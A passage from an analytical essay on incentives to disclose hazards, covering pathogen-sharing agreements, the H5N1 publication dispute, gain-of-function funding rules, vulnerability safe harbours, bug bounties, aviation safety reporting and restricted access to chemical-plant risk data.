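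By the framework's fifteenth year, the WHO had collected 350 million dollars, signed more than 100 contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. If manufacturers made 5 billion doses in a pandemic, the WHO's share would be 550 million doses. The money has already paid for laboratories and training, but the vaccine commitments haven't been tested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. During Covid-19, several governments restricted vaccine exports while their own people were waiting, and a contract between a company and the WHO might not prevent that.

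The framework also excludes seasonal influenza and all other pathogens. Its definition of covered materials leaves out genetic sequences, so a company that works only from a published sequence may never have to sign a contract.

It's hard to tell whether the framework has increased sharing. Countries have continued to send viruses, but most did so for decades before it existed. The best argument in its favour is that no country has repeated Indonesia's long refusal, though there could be other reasons for that.

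### How GISAID protects contributors

GISAID, which scientists set up during the same dispute, offers laboratories credit and some control over their data. GISAID (2011) still uses an influenza database agreement that requires anyone who publishes results to acknowledge both the laboratory that took the sample and the one that sequenced it. Users must also make their best efforts to involve the sampling laboratory in the research, and may not pass data to people who haven't signed the agreement. Contributors keep any ownership rights they have. A contributor's local law applies to disputes involving that contributor, while disputes involving users go to arbitration in Germany.

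GISAID's terms address Indonesia's complaint about credit without making anyone wait for the data. They have probably persuaded some laboratories to share, since GISAID holds more than 17 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes and many countries post mainly there. But laboratories may also choose GISAID because many others already do.

The agreement also lets GISAID suspend users' access without notice, or end the agreement for no reason on 30 days' notice. A dozen scientists interviewed for *Science*'s *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021) described unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. In March 2023, GISAID cut off an international group that had analysed SARS-CoV-2 data from Chinese scientists. It restored the group's access after seeing proof that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team, The Hindu reported. The geneticist Francois Balloux suggested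 that GISAID might have cared more about keeping the Chinese laboratory as a contributor than about getting the analysis out quickly. If so, strict rules were increasing the supply of data but limiting its use. A month later, a *Science* investigation reported that researchers had lost access after criticising GISAID, which denied this but promised to improve its governance.

If GISAID's account is right, the dispute over the data feeds it ended in 2025 involves some real breaches, such as a dashboard that let anonymous visitors download the underlying data and use it without crediting anyone. But GISAID didn't accuse Nextstrain of this. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, say GISAID told them that its resources were limited and that few people downloaded the regional data files they prepared. They replied that those files were a by-product,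 and that one shared file could serve every tracking website with few resources.

GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the resulting family trees. Bedford and Neher thought this unworkable because they keep changing their methods, and they wanted to keep their analysis separate from GISAID's. GISAID says the two welcomed the offer but never followed it up. By February 2026 Nextstrain had paused its GISAID-based analyses indefinitely.

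Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement, WHO needs a trustworthy viral database* argues that the world can't rely on a private body that can cut off access on its own. It proposes a WHO database with open but traceable access, based on a framework its authors had developed. This could keep the rules on crediting data contributors while giving excluded users somewhere to appeal. But governments that distrust the WHO might not post data there, and without data the database would be of little use, even if it were well governed.

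### Travel bans after Omicron

Credit for reporting a hazard doesn't compensate a country for the trade it loses as a result. On 25 November 2021, scientists in South Africa announced a new SARS-CoV-2 variant, which they and colleagues in Botswana had found by sequencing. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. The WHO, which named the variant Omicron on 26 November, advised against blanket travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

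Omicron was already elsewhere before the announcement, as Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. The United States kept its restrictions until 31 December, by which time the variant was spreading widely among Americans.

South African scientists continued to share genomes after this episode, and in 2022 they gave early warning of two more branches of Omicron. The episode is therefore weak evidence that punishing openness leads to secrecy, although people often cite it as proof. The scientists had a strong professional reason to publish, while hotel workers and exporters bore much of the cost. The fear of secrecy is still reasonable, because a government could decide to silence its scientists next time, and outsiders might never find out.

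### The unfinished pandemic annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain in the influenza framework to other pathogens. It leaves the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a share of the vaccines, drugs and tests they were making, with a target of 20%. Munoz Tellez (2025), in an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, notes that they would donate at least 10% of their production. The WHO would get the rest of its share at affordable prices.

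Governments still disagree about how to tie access to benefits. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries want a database that scientists everywhere can use easily. Many poorer countries want guarantees of vaccines and medicines first, and some would allow access only to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO. The drug industry's representative said open access had worked "incredibly well" for Covid-19. Open access did work well for vaccine developers, but many of the countries now asking for contracts received doses much later than richer ones.

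Neither side's proposal solves the whole incentive problem. A proposal published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, would distribute the 20% according to public health risk and need. That is a fair way to allocate vaccines, but a country that reported an outbreak would get no more than an equally needy neighbour that did not report one. Supplying products gives all countries a reason to support the system, but it gives each country much less reason to report first and does nothing about travel bans.

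The original deadline for the annex was May 2026. Negotiators met again from 2 to 13 November but still had no final text, and the target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Countries can't begin considering ratification until the Assembly adopts the annex (Hindustan Times, *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*), so at the end of 2026 the agreement's promises of vaccines are not binding on anyone. In September, the points still open included which pathogens the system would cover and which databases it would recognise (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

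### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Software researchers have worried more about legal action. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems, was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. He planned to show that an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had fixed the flaw in April, but many customers didn't know how serious it was. The two companies withdrew the talk, and Cisco had the slides cut out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. Both companies went to court that day, and the next day he agreed to a settlement that barred him from repeating the talk.

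Copies of his slides spread online, so the lawsuit did little to keep the information secret, but it may have discouraged other researchers. In a 2016 survey by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Some of them might instead publish without warning the vendor, and others might say nothing.

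Many organisations now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. The Pentagon adopted such a policy in November 2016, and in 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to do the same. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. Belgium went further in 2023 by protecting researchers in law, on conditions that include reporting the flaw to the national cybersecurity centre and not publishing it without permission. Researchers who test AI models have asked for similar protection.

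A company can bind itself not to take legal action against a researcher, but its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or another company whose data the researcher happened to see. The Justice Department's policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. It also doesn't prevent private lawsuits, so it would not have protected Lynn, whose case was one.

By March 2024, the Pentagon had received more than 50,000 reports of security flaws through its standing programme, which normally pays nothing. This suggests many people will report flaws for free if they can do so legally. However, nobody knows how many would have reported them without legal permission, and the same policy also gave them an address to write to and staff who would reply, which may have encouraged reports too.

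### Paying for reports

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that Google had paid about 580,000 dollars over three years in 501 Chrome bounties, and Mozilla about 570,000 dollars in 190 Firefox bounties. Rewarded reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the flaws each browser's developers fixed, and the programmes cost less per flaw than hiring researchers would have.

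Larger bounties increase the number of vulnerability reports only slightly. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate a median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling a bounty would increase reports by about 7 to 15%. This estimate describes typical programmes and may not apply to the rare flaws for which spyware companies pay millions. Researchers also work for reputation, experience and enjoyment. They choose targets partly by how likely they are to find something, which may be why some moved away from the code of Project Glasswing's partners.

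Payment can also attract bad reports. The volunteer-led project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. It still accepted unpaid reports.

Bounties increase reports to vendors, but they can reduce what everyone else learns, because some vendors use payment to buy silence. Many bounty programmes forbid researchers to publish without the company's consent, which removes the pressure of a disclosure deadline. In the worst known case, Uber used its bounty programme in 2016 to pay 100,000 dollars to two hackers who had stolen data on 57 million people, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

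### Confidential reports in aviation

A report of a near miss between two aircraft is usually of no use to an attacker, so the main obstacle to disclosure is the reporter's fear of punishment. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it within their own company, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

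The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a detachable strip carrying their name. NASA's analysts may phone with questions, then date-stamp and return the strip, remove identifying details and add the account to a public database. They report urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them.

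The reporter gets limited immunity. If the FAA later finds a violation, it won't impose a fine or suspension provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning of it.

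The FAA can still record the violation, but a federal regulation prevents it from using the report as evidence unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in breach of these terms.

Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to around 100,000 a year before the pandemic. Some of the growth came from airlines' own programmes, which forward their reports to NASA. NASA warns that its counts can't measure how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in near-miss reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more people trust the system enough to report.

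Denmark provides a clearer test of whether protection increases reporting. A 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an aviation safety group. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection doesn't explain the whole increase. But controllers had previously faced penalties for mistakes, and compulsory reporting would probably have produced far fewer reports if they had still feared punishment.

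It's much harder to show that reporting made flying safer. Reports have led officials to correct confusing charts, runway markings and procedures, and fatal airline accidents became much rarer after 1976. But the TWA crash also led the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Better training, radar and collision-avoidance equipment followed. The reporting system plausibly improved safety, and individual fixes support this, but no study has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

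### Comparing the promises

| Design | What the discloser gets | Who pays | If someone breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 influenza framework | Funding, and vaccines in a pandemic | Manufacturers | The WHO has a contract with the company, but no pandemic has tested it |
| GISAID | Credit and limits on resharing | Donors, and users who accept the restrictions | GISAID can exclude a user, but has few outside checks on itself |
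| Pandemic annex | A share of products for countries in need | Manufacturers | Not yet settled |
| Safe harbour | Freedom from some legal action | The organisation, which gives up a right to sue | The researcher can cite the promise in court |
| Bug bounty | Money and credit | The vendor | The researcher can complain to the platform or stop reporting |
| US aviation reporting | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Taxpayers | A regulation limits the FAA's use of the report, and the reporter has a dated receipt |

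The strongest evidence is that people report more when they have less fear of punishment. Denmark had a very large increase in reports, and the Pentagon received thousands without offering money. Bounties also increase reports, though paying more has a modest effect. Promising credit probably helps, since Indonesia objected strongly to losing it, but GISAID's size doesn't prove that its terms caused laboratories to share. The evidence for promising vaccines in return for viruses comes largely from Indonesia, and there is even less evidence that travel bans will make countries hide outbreaks.

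Aviation's protection for people who report hazards would also be hard to copy for viruses. NASA can keep its promise of confidentiality by removing a name, but an outbreak report is useful only if it identifies the place, which leads other governments to impose travel bans. Protection would therefore have to come from the governments that might punish the reporting country. They could agree in advance to limit travel bans or compensate a country that reports early, but they would have to keep that agreement while their own voters were frightened.

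## Publishing research that shows how to make a pathogen more dangerous

Some dual-use research creates a danger that exists only in a laboratory, such as a virus altered to spread more easily. Many altered pathogens would have no vaccine or drug ready. In the earlier loss model, publication did more harm than silence when no defence existed. Scientists and editors have still published nearly all of this work.

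### Three papers before 2011

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia, who had been trying to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. Their altered mousepox virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that a similar change to smallpox could defeat the vaccine. The researchers had hesitated to publish, but decided that other scientists needed the warning. An American group later made a similar virus to test treatments, but this also gave more people experience of making one.

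In July 2002 *Science* published a paper by Eckard Wimmer's group in New York, which had used US Defense Department funding to build infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. Wimmer presented the work as a warning that people could recreate a virus after its eradication, a risk that matters when deciding whether to stop vaccinating. Several members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the publication. In February 2003 the editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they should modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. This left the decision to people who usually know more about virology than about terrorism. The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise on such questions.

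The board's first case was the 1918 influenza virus, which government scientists had reconstructed. The US health secretary asked for the board's opinion only days before *Science* was due to publish the paper in October 2005. The board voted unanimously for publication and asked for a clearer account of the public health benefits. *Science*'s editor, Donald Kennedy, said afterwards that he would have published it anyway. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy objected that the genome was in effect a design for a weapon of mass destruction. The danger has probably shrunk since, though nobody could have counted on that in 2005. A related virus caused the 2009 pandemic, and in a 2010 study the vaccine against it also protected mice from the 1918 virus.

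### The H5N1 papers

According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result in ferrets by a different method. Both teams had US government funding. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

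H5N1 rarely infected people, but by January 2012 it had killed 59% of those with laboratory-confirmed infections (340 of 577). *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over that figure. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because it left out people who never became ill enough to go to hospital. Other researchers replied that blood surveys supported a fatality rate between 30% and 80%. The dispute did not settle whether to publish, because even a 1% fatality rate would be terrible in a pandemic that infected billions of people.

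In December 2011 the advisory board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said on 20 December that the health department had agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented.

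The government intervened only after both teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had discussed his in public. In 2007 the board had proposed a way to identify such research much earlier. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the proposal was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

On 30 December the WHO warned that the new research could undermine its 2011 influenza framework, as documents collected by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy show. If the United States withheld findings about H5N1 from countries where the virus was infecting people, Indonesia's old complaint that it shared viruses and got little in return would look justified.

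In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned a 60-day pause but ended it only after a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it didn't settle what to do with the two finished papers. In February 2012 a WHO meeting of influenza experts and officials favoured publishing both in full after a delay.

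The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses did seem to have both properties. They doubted that natural viruses would evolve the same way, and pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible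 strain before it spread. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, later complained to NIH that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication.

Eighteen experts read the same manuscript and disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Reviewers of the more recent paper on gaps in DNA screening also disagreed. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that their opinions varied with their tolerance for risk. Material was removed until every reviewer was satisfied, which gave the most cautious reviewers outsized influence. A majority vote prevents any one reviewer from vetoing a paper, but it lets twelve people override six who foresee a possible catastrophe.

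NIH's director endorsed the board's new advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. The government granted permission a week later. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Sharing the methods with only some people

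According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the chair explained that the board had never wanted to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. In December NIH had promised a secure way to share them. No such system existed by the end of March, and the board called for one again, while acknowledging that many of the obstacles were legal.

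Export law was one obstacle. The United States generally exempts basic research from export controls if scientists intend to publish it. A paper for selected readers might lose that exemption, so its authors could need a licence to send it abroad. Someone also had to choose the readers. H5N1 was infecting birds in several countries, and the WHO's influenza network had more than 130 national laboratories. A list drawn up in Washington would have offended the countries it left out, and a broad list would not have kept the research secret for long.

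Suppose ten people at each of 130 laboratories could read the methods, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 12% in the first year and 73% over ten years. A software embargo usually ends within months, but a method for altering a virus could remain dangerous for decades. Databases with tiered access are a later attempt to address this problem, but in 2012 the practical choice was between publishing the methods and suppressing them.

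### The withheld botulinum sequence

In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. After consulting several US agencies, they and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence and planned to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed.

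While the sequence was secret, other scientists could not use it to check the claim or develop a test. It became public in 2014, and the toxin turned out to be a hybrid of known types. In 2015 an independent team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, so the main reason for secrecy had been wrong.

Withholding the sequence was reasonable if the first antitoxin results were right, since publication could have helped an attacker while doctors had no treatment. But the scientists needed a second laboratory to test those results quickly. They could have arranged that without telling the public, so the case supports prompt private checks more than immediate publication. It also shows that secrecy can last longer because it keeps outsiders from testing the reason for it.

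### Horsepox

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans's group at the University of Alberta, which had built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Horsepox seems to have died out in nature and isn't known to be a serious danger to people. But it is closely related to smallpox, and critics said the paper made smallpox easier to recreate. Two other journals had rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research decided unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks.

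The company that paid for the work wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, but in 2019 the United States approved one based on a different virus, so it's hard to argue that the world needed horsepox for this purpose. Evans replied to his critics that the poliovirus paper had already shown what was possible. That is partly true, but smallpox has a much larger genome than polio, and an attacker learns more from a demonstration on a close relative than from a general principle. The two rejections did little to keep the work secret, because the authors needed only one journal to accept it.

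### What defenders gained

The H5N1 papers answered an important question by showing that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. According to the board, scientists had not known this before. But governments would also have learned it from the redacted versions, so the case for full publication depends on what defenders gained from the details that redaction would have removed.

Surveillance is the most plausible benefit. When H5N1 infected American dairy workers in 2024, CDC scientists searched the viral genomes for changes associated with adaptation to mammals, which is roughly the use the majority had predicted. But the scientists drew on many studies, including safer ones, and nobody has measured how much the two papers added. The dissenters' doubt about timing also still applies, because the first warning may come from a patient who has already infected others.

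The benefit for vaccines is less direct. Vaccine makers mainly need to know whether immunity to one strain will work against another, and the H5N1 papers did not study that. The papers might help officials choose which strains to prepare for first. That could save many lives in a pandemic, but it is untested because there has been no H5N1 pandemic.

### What a paper leaves out

A written method leaves out much of what a laboratory worker knows. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong before a test confirms it. Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons, interviewed the poliovirus team and found that one important step depended on skills that newcomers had to learn in the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s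 failed, and it later killed people with a chemical weapon instead.

A published method is most useful to trained virologists who would not have had the idea themselves, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The need for tacit knowledge is little protection against them, because their training has given them much of it. An attacker can be a trained scientist. The FBI concluded, for example, that a US Army scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

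The barrier can also fall as companies sell more laboratory services and computers give better advice. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes an analysis of a 2025 trial in which novices used AI chatbots in a laboratory. The chatbots often gave wrong advice, which held the novices back along with their lack of hands-on skill. Better chatbots might remove part of the barrier, but the trial can't show how much would remain.

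### Why a quiet record proves little

Nobody is known to have used any of these papers to cause harm, which rules out frequent misuse. If misuse happened once every five years on average, the chance of seeing no cases in the 25 years since the mousepox paper would be below 1%.

It says almost nothing about a rare catastrophe. Suppose the papers together create a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, for an average of 10,000 deaths a year. The chance of 25 quiet years would then be

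$$e^{-25/1000}\approx 97.5\%,$$

compared with 100% if the papers created no risk at all. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give the harmless one a probability of only about 50.6%.

Software researchers have a much better record to learn from because attackers exploit hundreds of new flaws every six months. With pathogen research, people have to estimate the risk by considering how many readers are capable and malicious, how difficult the work is and what defences are available. These estimates are poor, but they are more informative than the lack of a disaster so far, partly because a failed attempt might have gone unnoticed.

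### From publication rules to funding rules

Since 2012 the US government has mostly tried to prevent dangerous experiments by controlling their funding. A policy of March 2012 required extra review of federally funded research that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and might have any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The health department added stricter rules for H5N1 in February 2013. One of them, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, allowed funding only if the altered virus could also arise naturally. If a virus would never appear outside the laboratory, making it creates a risk and research on how to fight it has little value.

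The 2013 rules also required that scientists expect to share the results broadly, so the department should not fund a study too dangerous to publish. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of 2011, but it only works if reviewers can predict the results, and the mousepox team had not predicted theirs.

After safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding in October 2014 for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework for reviewing proposals. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn little about the risky experiments. Epstein criticized it mainly for dropping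 the "No Blue Sky" principle.

The 2024 policy never fully took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered his science office to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

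The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the White House released it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bans federal funding for work that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include increasing transmissibility and recreating an extinct agent. Work that might produce such an outcome but isn't banned needs review by an independent body. The policy no longer relies on a list of agents. The table applies the policy's terms to the six cases.

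| Case | Likely result under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Mousepox | With US funding, the team would have had to stop when the result appeared and report it within 24 hours |
| Poliovirus | Probably no ban, since polio was not extinct and the team did not enhance it |
| 1918 influenza | Ban on recreating an extinct agent |
| H5N1 | Ban on increasing transmissibility |
| Botulinum toxin | No ban, since the scientists found the toxin in a patient and did not create it |
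| Horsepox | No ban, since a company paid for the work |

The policy does much less about publication. It recommends that journals consider reviewing sensitive manuscripts more closely, but they don't have to. A laboratory may also have to warn a journal before submitting such a manuscript. The policy allows purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list. A scientist could therefore publish a dangerous design without breaking the funding ban, as long as nobody used federal money to make it.

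Laboratories that fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years. This gives them a reason to check their work carefully, but it also penalises honest mistakes. Aviation's reporting system instead protects people who report their errors.

Critics disagree about whether the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology expects it to hinder responses to outbreaks, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the vague wording too loosely or too strictly, according to a news summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* urged agencies to adopt objective criteria. Without them, two reviewers could classify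 the same experiment differently, as the H5N1 reviewers did.

The policy's timetable is also unclear. One clause gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria could not attack it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and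 plants. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it.

Some of the authors had been working towards mirror life themselves, which makes the warning more credible because they were arguing against their own research. They could also describe the danger without publishing a working method, because none existed, and the people who most needed the warning could act on it by not starting the work. The H5N1 board lacked this advantage because it had to judge finished experiments.

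The 2026 US policy's funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed this as what many of the warning's signatories had wanted. Private laboratories and other governments can still fund the work, and the warning could attract someone who had never thought of it. But that person would face years of difficult research without a method to follow, while funders can refuse a grant immediately. Publishing a warning this early therefore seems much safer than publishing a method later. The scientists may have overestimated the danger, but nobody can fully test their prediction without making the organism.

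## Controlled access to hazardous data

In 2012 nobody had a working system for sharing the H5N1 methods with selected scientists. Such a system has to be ready before a dangerous result appears. Someone must define a narrow class of hazardous data and check the identity and purpose of each person who requests access. The system logs what users do, and reviewers reconsider the definition of hazardous data as the science changes.

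Let $M$ be the expected harm from publishing the data openly. Controls prevent that harm unless attackers can get equivalent data elsewhere, with chance $o$, or someone leaks the controlled copy, with chance $\ell$. If $n$ honest users each lose $c$ through delay or refusal, and the two chances are independent, control reduces total harm when

$$(1-o)(1-\ell)M>nc.$$

Suppose $M$ is 1,000, $o$ is 10% and $\ell$ is 20%. Controls then prevent 720 units of harm, which justifies a loss of one unit for each of 200 researchers. If attackers instead have an 80% chance of finding the data elsewhere, controls prevent only 160 units of harm, less than the 200 units the researchers lose.

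### How controls fail

A vetted user can still misuse their access, and the risk grows with every user added. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, had passed security checks when he gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Controls also can't remove copies that people made earlier. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk biological data from the open web. Attackers may not need a copy if they can work out the secret from public sources. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible atomic bomb design from unclassified material at the request of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

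Controlled access delays honest users. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, uses committees to decide who may use certain human genetic data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that these committees can take months and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

The restricted class also tends to grow, because a reviewer who releases a file that later helps an attacker will get the blame, while few people will hear of a study that a refusal prevented. The problem is worse if every reviewer has a veto, as each did with the 2025 paper on DNA screening. If each of ten reviewers independently objects to 5% of harmless files, they block $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of them.

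### Emissions and accidents at chemical plants

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the figures for each factory since 1989 in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory needs no access controls, because an attacker can learn very little from last year's emissions.

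Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, and some evidence suggests that publication helped. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. But factories report their own figures, many of which are estimates, and Congress tightened other pollution laws during the same period. A factory can also stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a threshold amount, so its remaining releases disappear from the total. The economist Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Publication probably did reduce emissions, but by much less than the reported decline.

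Information about possible accidents is more useful to an attacker. Under a 1990 law, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must give the EPA a risk management plan. The plan includes a worst-case estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans online, but security officials feared that terrorists would use the database to choose targets. Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which restricted access to the worst-case information for a year while the government studied the risks and wrote permanent rules, according to an EPA fact sheet.

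*Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) quotes two government assessments published in April 2000. The Justice Department noted that almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, over 7,000 of them, put more than 1,000 people within range. The EPA concluded that publishing this information would probably make accidents significantly fewer and less severe. Both assessments may have been right, since a scenario that threatens thousands of people matters to them as well as to an attacker.

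The EPA and Department of Justice then issued a compromise rule. Members of the public can read the scenarios in 55 federal reading rooms, but they can't photocopy them and can see scenarios for only ten plants a month, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. An online service also tells people whether an address might be in a danger zone.

The monthly limit is well designed because most residents need only a few scenarios, while one person would need about 96 years to read those for all 11,510 plants the programme covered in 2023. Making people travel to a reading room is harder to defend. According to the safety consultancy Primatech, the EPA later said that reading rooms were not a realistic way for the public to get the plans. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, says more than 177 million Americans live in a worst-case zone,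 but the government's paperwork estimate for the access system covers about 385 respondents, including state and local agencies.

### What neighbours and first responders lost

During the Biden administration, the EPA launched an online tool showing the less sensitive parts of the plans, including each plant's chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements. In January 2025 a group of industry associations asked the agency to shut it down for security reasons, and in April the agency did. This in effect extended a control that Congress had written for worst-case scenarios to the rest of the plan.

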